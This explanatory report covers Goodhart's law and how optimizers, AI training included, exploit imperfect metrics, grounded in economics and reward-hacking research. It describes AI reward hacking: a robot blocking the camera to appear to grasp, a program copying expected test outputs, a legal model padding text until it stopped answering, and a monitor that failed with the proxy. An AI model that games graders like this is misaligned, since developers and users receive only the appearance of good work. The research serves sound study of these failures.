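# Why optimizers learn to satisfy their metrics, and what happens when a metric decides approval

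## Metrics, optimizers and the power to approve

A metric is a number that people use in place of something they care about but cannot easily observe, such as an exam mark for learning or a crime rate for public safety. Some metrics work well for years, then stop working after an institution starts to reward or punish people by them. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after a 1975 remark by the British economist Charles Goodhart. AI researchers have taken up the idea because they train systems by rewarding high scores, and those systems can score highly in ways that defeat the metric's purpose.

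A phone's step counter is a decent guide to how far someone walked if they check it only out of curiosity. Guangdong University of Foreign Studies, in southern China, announced that students would have to reach at least 10,000 steps a day on WeRun, the step counter inside the messaging app WeChat. Xia Luyu, a student there, told the news outlet Sixth Tone about shaking phones with roommates to raise the count, and about classmates with step-faking gadgets who could "gain 5,000 steps just by napping". Under the rule, a student with 10,000 recorded steps might have walked them, shaken the phone or used a gadget.

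The university presumably wanted its students to exercise. That is the *true objective*, which is what the people using a metric want, whether or not anyone can measure it. The step count is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for the true objective. The phone is the *grader*, which is whatever assigns the score. In other cases the grader may be a teacher, a set of software tests or another AI model. The student is an *optimizer*, which is any process that searches for or selects what scores higher. An optimizer doesn't need a mind. A training algorithm is one, and so is a firm that tries ten advertisements and keeps the one with the most clicks. The 10,000-step rule is a *gate*, a decision rule that grants approval when a score falls on one side of a threshold.

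The remaining term, *decision weight*, is how much a change in the score changes the chance of approval when true quality stays the same. Two students walk equally far, but one phone shows 9,900 steps and the other, after a bumpy bus ride, shows 10,100. Before the rule, this gap affected nobody, so the count had a decision weight of zero. Under the rule, the first student fails and the second passes, so the weight near the threshold is as large as it can be. The weight is lower well above the threshold, where a student whose phone already shows 14,000 steps gains nothing by shaking it.

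### What Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern said

Goodhart's remark was about monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks wanted to control inflation by steering an intermediate quantity, and they settled on the money supply, which can be measured in several ways. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart recalls that each country picked the measure that had so far kept the most stable relationship with nominal incomes. By 1975, many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and the other upheavals of 1973–74 would have disturbed them anyway, but the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures that the banks had chosen as targets.

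At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart concluded that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference papers in 1976, identifies his paper on British monetary management as the first reference to Goodhart's law. Goodhart meant the statement as a "humorous, throwaway line" and says he based it on limited observation, without deeper analysis.

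*What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) explains that the law concerns relationships that are statistically sound but depend heavily on the institutions in place when the data were collected. Step counts tracked walking when nobody gained anything by shaking a phone, but the university's rule gave its students a reason to do so. Goodhart also noticed that authorities who set a target often want to show that they met it, and may overlook manipulation they can see in order to claim success.

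Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on evaluating social programmes, proposed a broader, more pessimistic version in 1976. He wrote that the more heavily people rely on a social statistic to make decisions, the stronger the pressures to corrupt it become, and the likelier it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Campbell counted the corruption of the indicator and the distortion of the process as two laws.

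To illustrate how indicators become corrupted, Campbell compared vote totals and census figures from Chicago. Vote counting had elaborate safeguards and the census had few, yet people there distrusted the vote totals and widely trusted the census. Campbell thought they were right, because votes had always determined who got jobs, money and power, whereas politicians had until recently made little use of the census.

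To show how a metric can distort the process it measures, Campbell used the example of police departments judged by their clearance rates, the share of crimes solved. Officers could improve the rate by not recording complaints, which distorts only the number. But the sociologist Jerome Skolnick had also found that the metric changed what happened to criminals. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, probably including some that the burglar hadn't committed. Campbell took this evidence seriously but admitted that it was mostly anecdotal.

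The version of Goodhart's law that most people now quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’*, a 1997 paper on the auditing of British universities. FORRT's glossary entry *Goodhart’s Law* traces the sentence to page 308. Strathern was restating a formulation by the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin, and she followed it with an example about degree results. The more everyone expects an upper second, the less an upper second distinguishes one student from another. A measure can fail in this way without any cheating, because nearly everybody has reached the target.

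These statements differ in ways that affect how to test them. Goodhart describes a loss of information, in which a relationship that used to predict something stops predicting it. Campbell adds damage to the thing measured, so a school or a police force may end up worse than if nobody had measured it. Campbell also describes a matter of degree ("the more ... the more"), which calls for comparing metrics with more and less influence, or the same metric before and after it gained influence. Strathern's sentence reads as absolute, and a single target that remained a good measure would refute a literal reading of it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways metrics fail.

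### How training turns a score into behaviour

In the examples so far, people respond to a score because they understand what it will bring them. AI training produces a similar response mechanically. A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. It has some probability of giving each of a vast range of answers to a request, and *reinforcement learning* shifts those probabilities. The model attempts a task several times, and a grader gives each attempt a number, called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make attempts with above-average reward more likely and those with below-average reward less likely. The process then repeats with new attempts.

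Suppose a model writes four programs for the same exercise, and automatic tests award 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Two programs pass, so the average reward is 0.5. In a common form of the method, the algorithm then makes each passing program more likely, with a weight of 0.5, and each failing program less likely, with the same weight. Now suppose one of the passing programs solves the exercise, while the other merely contains the expected outputs, copied from the test file. Both still get a weight of 0.5, because the calculation uses the reward and the probability of each attempt but not the reason the reward was high.

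Many tasks, such as writing a tactful letter of condolence, have no automatic test. For these, developers commonly train a second model, called a *reward model*, to predict which answers people prefer. People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one in each pair. The reward model gives each answer a score. If answer A scores a and answer B scores b, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is usually 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)). Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three points gives about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the choices that people made. It can then grade millions of answers that no person will read, and its scores become the reward for the model that writes the answers.

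A reward model's score is two steps away from the true objective. It is a proxy for what people would pick in a quick comparison, which is itself a proxy for what would serve them well. Errors can enter at either step. In 2017 OpenAI described a robot that was being trained to grasp objects using human judgements of its behaviour. It learned instead to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The error came from the judges' limited view, and training reinforced the behaviour that exploited it. A model can learn such behaviour without any notion of a grader. Whether some models nonetheless come to pursue the grader's approval for its own sake is a separate question.

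### Two claims

The older sayings combine two claims that can be true or false independently. One is that selecting on an imperfect score also selects for its errors. A high score can come from high quality, an error that raises the score, or some of each, so anyone who picks the top scorers gets both. This happens even when nobody cheats. If the university had given prizes for the ten highest step counts without announcing them in advance, no student would have shaken a phone to win one, but the winners would still have included some people with bumpy commutes and over-sensitive phones. Searching a larger pool turns up rarer and bigger errors. How much true quality comes with them depends on the score, and it may be a lot.

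The other claim is that giving a metric weight in a decision directs this selection at it. Every score has errors, but they do little harm when nobody acts on the score, because nobody gains by finding them. Once the score affects approval, there is a benefit to raising it, and effort goes into the easiest way of doing so. If that is right, manipulation should increase with the score's weight and cluster around the point where the score changes the decision.

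*When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) measured that second pattern at a medical-device company that required roughly 5,000 employees to send at least 200 queries a month to an internal AI assistant, hoping that they would learn to use it. Queries per person bunched at the threshold, and 31% of all queries were repeats or had nothing to do with work. The company later lowered the requirement to 100, at different times in different branches, so the researchers could compare branches that had switched with branches that had not. Total queries fell by 30%. Repeated and off-task queries made up about 90% of the fall, and the change in other work-related queries was too small to distinguish from zero. Among sales staff, monthly sales rose by 7%.

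Much of the activity that the higher threshold added was therefore done to meet it. But the mandate was not a complete failure. First-time use rose significantly after the company introduced it, and more than two thirds of the queries were neither repeats nor off-task, though some of those may have been trivial questions that only looked like work. Campbell also knew of exceptions. The American cost-of-living index was regularly used in political decisions but still seemed relatively immune to distortion, and Campbell wanted researchers to find out how such indicators resisted it.

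### Official and actual decision weight

An institution worried about this can declare its metric *advisory*, meaning that people consult it but it is not supposed to settle a decision. The declaration sets the metric's official weight in decisions, but its actual weight depends on how decision-makers use it.

Suppose the university had dropped its rule and merely asked sports teachers to take step counts into account. If the teachers, who are busy, pass 95 of every 100 students who show 10,000 steps and 15 of every 100 equally active students who do not, reaching the mark raises a student's chance of passing by 80 percentage points. Shaking the phone is then nearly as worthwhile as it was under the rule. By contrast, a strict rule that nobody enforces gives a metric a high official weight but hardly any actual weight. To find the actual weight, someone has to look at cases where the score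 and the other evidence disagreed and see which one decided the outcome, because the regulations show only the official weight.

Ratings can have consequences even when they only provide information, as happened on a large online marketplace for freelance work. Employers rated freelancers publicly, and over six years the share of perfect five-star ratings rose from 33% to 85%. The platform also began to ask for a private rating that neither the freelancer nor future employers would see. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020) report in *Reputation Inflation* that average private ratings fell during this period while public ratings of the same jobs rose. Of the employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire a freelancer again, 28.4% publicly gave that person four or more stars.

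After ten months the platform started to show future employers each freelancer's average private rating, though they did not have to hire by it. The private ratings began to rise immediately, while the tone of the written reviews changed little, which suggests that employers had lowered their standards and were no happier with the work. Fear of retaliation is a poor explanation, because the platform released the ratings in batches and a freelancer could not normally tell who had given which one. Filippas and colleagues conclude that employers did not want to spoil a freelancer's prospects. Here the graders inflated the score without the freelancers having to do anything.

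People's beliefs about how much a metric counts may matter as much as how much it actually counts. Amazon closed an internal leaderboard of AI use over "tokenmaxxing", or running up AI use to look productive (a token is the small unit of text by which AI companies meter use). In revised guidelines, it told engineers that usage is not the goal, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive* (2026). But Amazon also says its AI metrics still count, though it admits they are flawed, as Tilo (2026) reported in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count*. Engineers who hear both messages have no good reason to assume that their usage doesn't count.

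At Meta the ranking was unofficial. One employee built a table of token use that covered more than 85,000 colleagues and displayed the top 250, after the company had told staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a focus of their 2026 reviews. Huxiu's *当Token成为绩效，员工被赶进新赛马场* (2026), a Chinese column on such rankings, reports that the table disappeared two days after it became public. After Meta laid off nearly 8,000 people in May, 26 employees sued, alleging that the company had weighed token use and AI activity in choosing whom to dismiss and had kept counting while people were on sick or parental leave. The allegation concerns Meta's use of such data in general, not this table specifically. Workers who find it plausible have a motive to inflate their token use, whether or not it is true.

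AI developers can select models on a metric without training on it. Suppose a company never rewards a model for passing its honesty test, but trains ten versions of the model, runs the test on each and releases the one with the best result. That version may have scored best partly because the test's errors favoured it. If engineers also revise their training methods after each disappointing result and keep the revisions that raise the score, they repeat this selection many times. This can happen even if the company calls the test advisory and no model has learned anything about it.

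## Why choosing by score ends up choosing the score's errors

When a company picks its best-scoring model, the harm from the test's errors depends on what the errors look like and on the *optimization pressure*, meaning how hard the optimizer searches or selects on the proxy. The number of versions the company tries is one measure of this pressure. An example with only three possible answers is small enough to work out exactly.

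### Three answers and an imperfect score

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) describes a model that gives one of three answers to a request. An answer's true quality is the probability that it is acceptable.

| Answer | Probability | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Fair | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Bad | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

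The score is 60% true quality and 40% some irrelevant feature, such as a confident tone. The bad answer gets full marks for the feature, which is just enough to put it ahead of the good one. On the model's ordinary output, the score still correlates closely with true quality, at about 0.88, because the bad answer is rare.

Gans then trains the model to favour high-scoring answers. If the training is strong enough, the model gives the bad answer nearly every time, and average quality falls from 0.743 to 0.4. The same thing can happen without any training if the model draws n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest score, a method called *best-of-n*. Gans does not calculate this case, so the figures below were calculated for this report.

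The bad answer wins if it is drawn at least once, which has probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ. The fair answer wins only if all n draws give the fair answer, which has probability 0.49ⁿ. Otherwise, the good answer wins.

| Answers drawn (n) | Chance that the bad answer wins | Expected true quality | Expected proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.743 | 0.552 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.844 | 0.613 |
| 16 | 28% | 0.762 | 0.626 |
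| 100 | 87% | 0.466 | 0.637 |

The first few draws help a lot because they cut the fair answer's share from 49% to 6%. Quality peaks at n = 4. After that, there is little left to gain from avoiding the fair answer, and each further draw mainly adds another chance for the bad answer to appear. From n = 19 onwards, the user would be better off with the model's first answer. The expected score rises throughout, so somebody who watched only the score would think the answers kept improving.

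### Four ways for a metric to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant's classification, mentioned earlier, has four types. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes them briefly, and several of the works below use them.

In the *regressional* type, the proxy equals the goal plus some noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best. If quality and noise are independent and both follow a normal distribution, the expected quality of a candidate who scores s points above average is

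s × (variance of quality) / (variance of quality + variance of noise).

When the two variances are equal, a candidate who scores ten points above average has an expected quality five points above average. The score overstates the candidate's quality, but anyone who knows the variances can correct for this. A higher score still means higher expected quality, so this type alone cannot explain the three-answer example, where more selection eventually lowers quality.

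That example belongs mainly to the *extremal* type, in which the relationship between proxy and goal changes at the extremes. The better of the two common answers gets the higher score, but at the very top of the scale, higher scores go with lower quality. *Embedded Agency* points out that extremal failure is harder to anticipate than regressional failure, because behaviour changes sharply as the optimizer gets stronger.

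*Causal* failures happen when the proxy and the goal are correlated, but changing the proxy does not change the goal. For example, long answers may tend to be better because informative writers have more to say, but a model that learns to pad its answers makes them longer without making them more informative. Best-of-n selection cannot fail this way in Gans's example because it doesn't change the answers. Training could, if the model learned to add the irrelevant feature to every answer. Giving the good answer full marks for that feature would raise its score by 0.32 without improving its quality.

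The *adversarial* type requires someone who games the metric for their own gain, like the students who shook their phones. Nobody does this in the example of the three answers. A real failure can belong to more than one type.

### What the theorems assume

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines when there exists a proxy that is safe to optimize, however hard one tries. It compares *policies*, rules giving the probability of each action in each situation. A proxy is *unhackable* if no change of policy that raises the expected proxy reward lowers the expected true reward.

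Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable to the owner. If the owner rewards it only for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is unhackable, because each extra point means one more clean room and the robot can neglect at most the kitchen in exchange, which is worth no more. If the owner rewards only the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would rather have those two clean. Rooms can safely be left out of the reward here as long as their combined value is no greater than that of each room it includes.

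The safe case stops being safe once the robot may act at random. A robot that always cleans the kitchen earns a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 0. Another robot cleans the attic one day in ten and otherwise does nothing. It earns 0.1 on both, so the proxy ranks it above the first robot even though its true reward is lower. Skalse and colleagues prove that over the set of all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. For any finite set of policies, unhackable pairs outside these two cases always exist.

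This is a demanding standard, as the paper acknowledges. One bad pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if no training algorithm would move from the better policy to the worse. Gans's score is hackable by this definition, yet using it to choose the best of four answers is clearly better than choosing none. The theorem rules out an unconditional guarantee but does not show how often optimization does harm.

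*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several things in a world of limited resources and gives an AI system a goal that mentions only some of them. The paper derives the conditions under which optimizing any such goal indefinitely drives the person's total utility arbitrarily low. As Skalse and colleagues summarize it, the result applies when each additional unit of a good adds less utility and requires giving up more of the other goods.

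A toy example with made-up numbers shows how leaving something out of a goal can reduce utility. Two goods, a and b, share ten units of resources, and utility is ln a + ln b, but the goal includes only a. Optimization helps at first, raising utility from 2.20 to 3.22 as a goes from one unit to five. At nine units utility is back to 2.20, and at 9.99 it is −2.30. It keeps falling without limit as the optimizer moves what remains of b to a. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe two changes that can lead to better outcomes. The designers can let the reward refer to everything that matters, or the person can revise the goal as the system runs.

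### Why the true reward rises before it falls

Both the three-answer example and the toy case improve before they deteriorate. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains this pattern geometrically. It represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later actions counting for less. All possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. A reward function is a direction in this space, and a policy's expected reward is how far it lies in that direction.

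Suppose someone is walking across a room where the true objective is to get as far north as possible, but the proxy rewards progress in a direction 60° east of north. In the middle of the room, following the proxy also takes them further north. Then they reach a wall that runs from north-west to south-east. They can still raise the proxy by following the wall south-east, but each step takes them further south. The proxy and the true objective are the same as before, but the wall blocks every move that would improve both.

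If the proxy had pointed only 30° east of north, the walker would have turned north-west at the same wall and kept gaining on both the proxy and the true goal. A more accurate proxy is therefore less likely to produce a fall. More optimization makes a fall more likely, because the walker reaches more walls, and any of them may turn the walker the wrong way.

Karwowski and colleagues measured how often this happens in simulations of small artificial worlds, including grids, cliffs, trees and randomly generated environments. For each true reward, they built ten proxies, ranging from close copies to unrelated rewards, and increased the optimization pressure step by step. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. Because the rewards were randomly generated, this figure does not show how often carefully designed proxies would fail. It also leaves out proxies that were bad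 from the start.

The same geometry gives a rule for when to stop training. The designer sets an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, and training stops when the proxy gains too little per unit of distance travelled to guarantee that the true reward is still rising. In the simulations, the rule prevented every fall but lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. It loses reward because it stops when any true reward within the angle limit could start to fall, even if the actual one is still rising. It would stop even the walker whose proxy is only 30° off, because a true objective 30° to the proxy's other side would start to fall at the wall. The rule also needs a correct limit on the angle, which a designer may not have.

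### Errors with heavy tails

The reassuring formula for regressional failure assumes that very large errors are extremely rare. Under a normal distribution, errors larger than six standard deviations are more than a million times rarer than errors larger than three. But some errors follow a *power law*, under which doubling the size of an error might make it only four times rarer. Software can produce such errors, for example if a bug awards a million points for an empty answer.

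In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) model the score as the goal plus a discrepancy. If the discrepancy is normally distributed, Goodhart's law appears only in a very weak form. If it follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, score and goal are negatively correlated among the top scores. An extremely high score is then far more likely to come from an extremely large error than from extremely high quality.

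A correlation measured across all candidates is therefore little help in predicting the score's errors among the best-scoring ones. A second formal treatment, *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), drops the assumption that error and goal are independent. That assumption is often unrealistic because the features that fool a grader may be more common in bad work than in good.

### How OpenAI measured the effect in language models

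*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the best-known measurement of how true quality changes as a language model optimizes against a reward model. The models it used were far weaker than today's. Having people judge enough answers would have cost too much, so the paper replaced them with a large reward model of 6 billion parameters, which it called the gold model.

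Gao and colleagues used the gold model to compare 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these comparisons to serve as proxies. They then optimized a language model against a proxy, by reinforcement learning or best-of-n, and scored the results with the gold model. Because they had defined the gold model's scores as the true objective, they could measure both the proxy score and the true score at every stage.

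They tracked optimization by how far the model's answer probabilities had moved from their starting values, using a measure called *KL divergence*. For best-of-n it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.64 for four answers, 5.9 for a thousand and about 10 for 60,000. With d for the square root of this divergence, the following curves fitted the gold score R, set to zero at the start:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
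- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

For best-of-n, α is the initial rate of improvement and β determines how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve also rises and then falls, but over a larger divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it at up to 60,000 and found that it predicted the results well. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimization. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

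Gao and colleagues relate these results to Manheim and Garrabrant's types of failure. Regressional failure alone would make the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score but never fall. Because the gold score did fall, they attribute the β term mostly to extremal failure, in which the optimized answers lie outside the range on which the proxy was trained. They did not expect adversarial failure, because their models were too weak for it, and they warned that the curves might not hold for more capable models. The experiment also leaves out the error that arises because people's recorded judgements can differ from what they want.

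Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the model drifts from its starting point. In these experiments, the penalty allowed a higher proxy score for a given amount of drift, but the gold score depended only on the amount of drift. The penalty worked like stopping training early, though according to the paper this may depend on the training settings.

Gans's three answers show why a penalty might have this effect. In Gans's formula for training with a drift penalty, an answer's new probability is proportional to its old one times e^(score/λ), where a larger λ means a stronger penalty. By this reference's calculation, expected quality is 0.850 at λ = 0.02 and 0.555 at λ = 0.005. The stronger penalty helps because it limits how far the model moves, though it does nothing to distinguish the bad answer from the good one.

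How much movement is safe depends on how well the proxy has learned what people want. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. They conclude that the attainable improvement grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of ln M and the permitted divergence. Divergence beyond about ln M therefore brings no further improvement and risks harm.

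Under this rule, the limit set by the data rises by only about 41% when the number of comparisons is squared. The theory assumes normally distributed gold scores, but the curve fitted well even though the actual scores departed from a normal distribution. The fit does not settle the exact formula, because for the smallest proxies a curve in ln M did about as well as one in √(ln M).

### A legal model that stopped answering

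*Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) reports a small experiment that shows how a proxy can rise without any gain in correctness. Sahoo and Shenk trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on yes-or-no questions about law. The reward counted citations, legal jargon and length, and did not depend on whether the answer was right. They recorded accuracy separately as a *held-out measure*, which is a measure of what people want from the optimizer that isn't used to reward it or give it feedback.

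During training, the average reward rose from about −0.5 to 1.7, while accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50% (chance level) to 7.2%. Accuracy fell because the model mostly stopped giving answers, which counted as incorrect, and not because it had started to get the law wrong. The share of its responses containing a properly formatted "yes" or "no" dropped from 90% before training to 10.9% afterwards.

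The most likely explanation is that the responses were cut off before they reached the answer. The instructions put the answer at the end, and responses could be no longer than 256 tokens. The reward continued to increase with length beyond that limit, so the responses grew until they filled it. Sahoo and Shenk cannot distinguish this from a learned habit of not committing to an answer, but in either case the reward favored the text that took the answer's place. A test with a higher limit would help separate the two explanations, but they have not run one.

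The experiment used one model and one training run. Only about 35 of the trained model's responses contained an answer, and 66% of those were right, compared with 56% before training. That sample is too small to show whether the model kept its legal reasoning ability, and on a different set of test questions it answered five and got only one right. The reward was also unusually crude because it ignored correctness, which few developers would do. The study demonstrates the mechanism but gives little evidence of how common it is.

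A monitor meant to detect such failures can fail along with the proxy if it shares the proxy's weaknesses. Sahoo and Shenk built a second score to flag text that merely looked lawyerly. It depended mostly on length, which the reward was already increasing, so after training almost every response scored near the maximum and the score no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

### When optimizing a proxy does no harm

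People often select by imperfect scores, mostly without disaster, and the results above are consistent with that. In about four fifths of Karwowski and colleagues' simulations, the true reward did not rise and then fall. In the three-answer example, choosing the highest-scoring answer from any number of draws between 2 and 18 beats taking the first answer. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) counts optimization as reward hacking only if the optimized policy achieves less true reward than the *base policy*, the behaviour under which the proxy correlated with the true reward. By this standard, choosing the highest-scoring of 16 answers is not reward hacking, though it misses most of the possible gain, but choosing the highest-scoring of 19 is.

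The theorems point to several conditions under which a proxy is safe to push:

- The errors are independent of quality and have thin tails, so a higher score still means higher expected quality.
- The proxy leaves out nothing important that the optimizer could give up in exchange for a higher score.
- The optimizer chooses from a limited set of options, and the proxy ranks none of them above a better one.
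- The optimizer stays close to the behaviour on which people checked the proxy.

Any one of the first three can be enough within its own model. The last is the one that developers can most easily control, and Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, put a number on it. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy, and g the proxy's gain from optimization. The true reward then improves by at least

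r·g − √(1 − r²) · √(D − g²),

with both gains in standard deviations. D is a measure of drift: square each behaviour's new probability, divide by its old one, add up the results and subtract 1. It becomes very large when a rare behaviour becomes common.

In the three-answer example, r is 0.88. For the best of four answers, g is also 0.88 and D is 0.83, so the guaranteed improvement is 0.77 − 0.12 = 0.65 standard deviations, or about 0.10 in quality. For the best of 100, g rises only to 1.21 while D rises to 36.7, and the bound becomes 1.07 − 2.84 = −1.77. With three answers, the bound equals the actual change. In larger problems, the bound can be much too pessimistic because it assumes the worst true reward that fits the correlation. It also gives no guarantee if the optimized policy does something the base policy never did, since the correlation contains no information about such behaviour.

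In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that the favourable conditions are too narrow to rely on. Nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, they say, so general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimization. As the three-answer example shows, the proxy score alone gives no warning. But Gao and colleagues could measure the gold score, which let them predict it well beyond the range they had used to choose their formula. The argument is therefore strongest where nobody can judge true quality, or where a single failure would be irreversible.

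People are more likely to catch an error that the score rewards if they check selected outputs instead of random ones. Somebody who inspects ten random answers from Gans's model has an 82% chance of missing the bad one. The chance drops to 4% if each of the ten answers won a best-of-16 selection, because selection has made the error common. Checking selected answers helps only if the inspector can recognize a bad one, which the people who judged OpenAI's grasping robot could not do from their camera angle.

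## Why giving a score decision weight makes it worth manipulating

In Gans's three-answer example, the score's errors stay the same no matter how people use it. But people who gain from a higher score can add errors of their own, and they have more reason to when the score counts for more. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) works out how this affects the accuracy of decisions.

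### A lender and a score that borrowers can raise

In a simple version of their model, a lender wants to match the size of each loan to the borrower's creditworthiness but sees only a credit score. The score is the borrower's creditworthiness plus manipulation, meaning points the borrower adds without becoming more creditworthy, for example by opening or closing accounts. Each extra point increases the loan by w, the score's decision weight.

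Adding m points costs a borrower m²/(2g), where g is the borrower's gaming ability. Under this formula each further point costs more than the last, and the cost of going slightly beyond m is m/g per point. A point brings the borrower w, so the borrower keeps manipulating until m/g equals w. This gives

m = g × w.

At w = 0, nobody manipulates. Suppose half the borrowers have a gaming ability of 1 and the other half 3, so the average is 2 and the variance is 1. Quality also has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to gaming ability. At w = 0.5, the weaker manipulators add 0.5 points to their scores and the stronger ones add 1.5. The lender knows that the average manipulation is 1 point and subtracts it from every score. But the lender cannot tell the two groups apart, so the weaker manipulators' scores end up half a point too low and the stronger ones' half a point too high.

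If everyone were equally able to game the score, the subtraction would remove the manipulation completely. Frankel and Kartik stress that the lender loses information because people differ in how much they manipulate, not simply because they manipulate.

The lender's error on each loan has two parts. One is the share of the borrower's true quality that the lender ignores, which is 1 − w. The other is the borrower's unusual gaming ability, multiplied by w². Averaging over borrowers gives

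expected squared error = (1 − w)² + w⁴.

The manipulation term grows quickly with the score's weight because that weight determines both how much borrowers manipulate the score and how much the manipulated score affects the lender's decision.

| Weight w | Share of score variance due to quality | Error from ignoring quality | Error from manipulation | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
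| 0.5 | 80% | 0.250 | 0.063 | 0.313 |
| 0.59 | 74% | 0.168 | 0.121 | 0.289 |
| 0.68 | 68% | 0.101 | 0.217 | 0.318 |
| 0.8 | 61% | 0.040 | 0.410 | 0.450 |
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 1 | 1 |

At a weight of zero the score is perfectly accurate, but the lender ignores it and gives everyone the same loan. At a weight of one the lender trusts the score fully and does no better than if it had ignored the score. Every weight in between beats both, so in this model the lender does best by giving a manipulable score some weight, but less than full weight.

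The stakes determine how much less. If a larger loan were worth ten times as much to borrowers, they would manipulate ten times as much at any given weight, and the error would be (1 − w)² + 100w⁴. The best weight would then be 0.16, with an error of 0.77, and using any weight above about 0.26 would be worse than ignoring the score. Schools, welfare programmes and hospitals have since provided field evidence on what happens when stakes rise.

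### Why refitting the rule is not enough

A lender who doesn't anticipate manipulation might look at data from before the score affected decisions, find that the score matches quality perfectly, and set w = 1. Borrowers then manipulate their scores, and quality soon accounts for only half of the variance in them. The lender refits the rule to the new data and gets a weight of 0.5. Manipulation falls, which makes the scores more reliable, so the next refit gives 0.8. Further refits give 0.61 and 0.73, and the weight eventually settles at about 0.68, where refitting no longer changes it and the error is 0.318.

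A lender who commits in advance to a weight of 0.59 has an error of only 0.289. Borrowers manipulate less under that rule, so their scores would justify a weight of 0.74, but the lender deliberately keeps the weight at 0.59.

Frankel and Kartik explain the advantage by comparing two effects of a small cut in the weight from 0.68. The refitted weight is the best fit to the scores, so a small departure from it adds almost no error. But the cut also reduces manipulation, which makes every score more informative, and this gain is roughly proportional to the cut. Going from 0.68 to 0.59 adds 0.031 to the error by underweighting the scores, but it lowers the error that would remain under the best-fitting weight from 0.318 to 0.258.

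The commitment is hard to keep. Once borrowers have acted, the lender could reduce the error from 0.289 to 0.258 by switching to 0.74, but borrowers who expected this would manipulate more in the first place. Competition makes it harder, because a bank that doesn't use all the useful information it has is at a disadvantage to other banks. Frankel and Kartik therefore treat the refitted weight as a prediction of what a competitive market will do, and suggest that a government could improve accuracy by intervening. When a lender has several measures, they recommend moving weight towards those that are harder to manipulate. For example, the length of someone's credit history may deserve more weight than their current use of credit.

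These conclusions come from a model that allows only rules under which each point counts equally and assumes that the lender cares only about quality. If gaming ability is useful, the advice can reverse. A student who is good at preparing for a test, for example, may also do well in later courses. With the variances used above, a college should give the test more than the refitted weight once gaming ability makes up more than 38% of what it wants to predict. Manipulation also need not destroy information. In the classic economic models of signalling, better candidates can raise their scores more easily, so everyone makes an effort and the scores still reveal who is better.

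### When approval depends on a threshold

Many decisions use a threshold, so an extra point matters only if it takes someone across it. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) studies this case with the example of a school that selects pupils by the number of books in their homes. The number is a good predictor of success at school, but parents who know the rule can fill an attic with unread books. Parents who do this have found a *hidden path to approval*, a way of getting approved by raising the score without meeting the standard the approver believes is being applied.

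In the model, the school publishes its rule and each family responds. A family buys books only if the books would turn a rejection into an acceptance and cost less than a place is worth to the family. Families just below the threshold therefore buy books, and those far below it or already above it do nothing. This matches what Gong and colleagues found at the medical-device company, where queries bunched at the required number.

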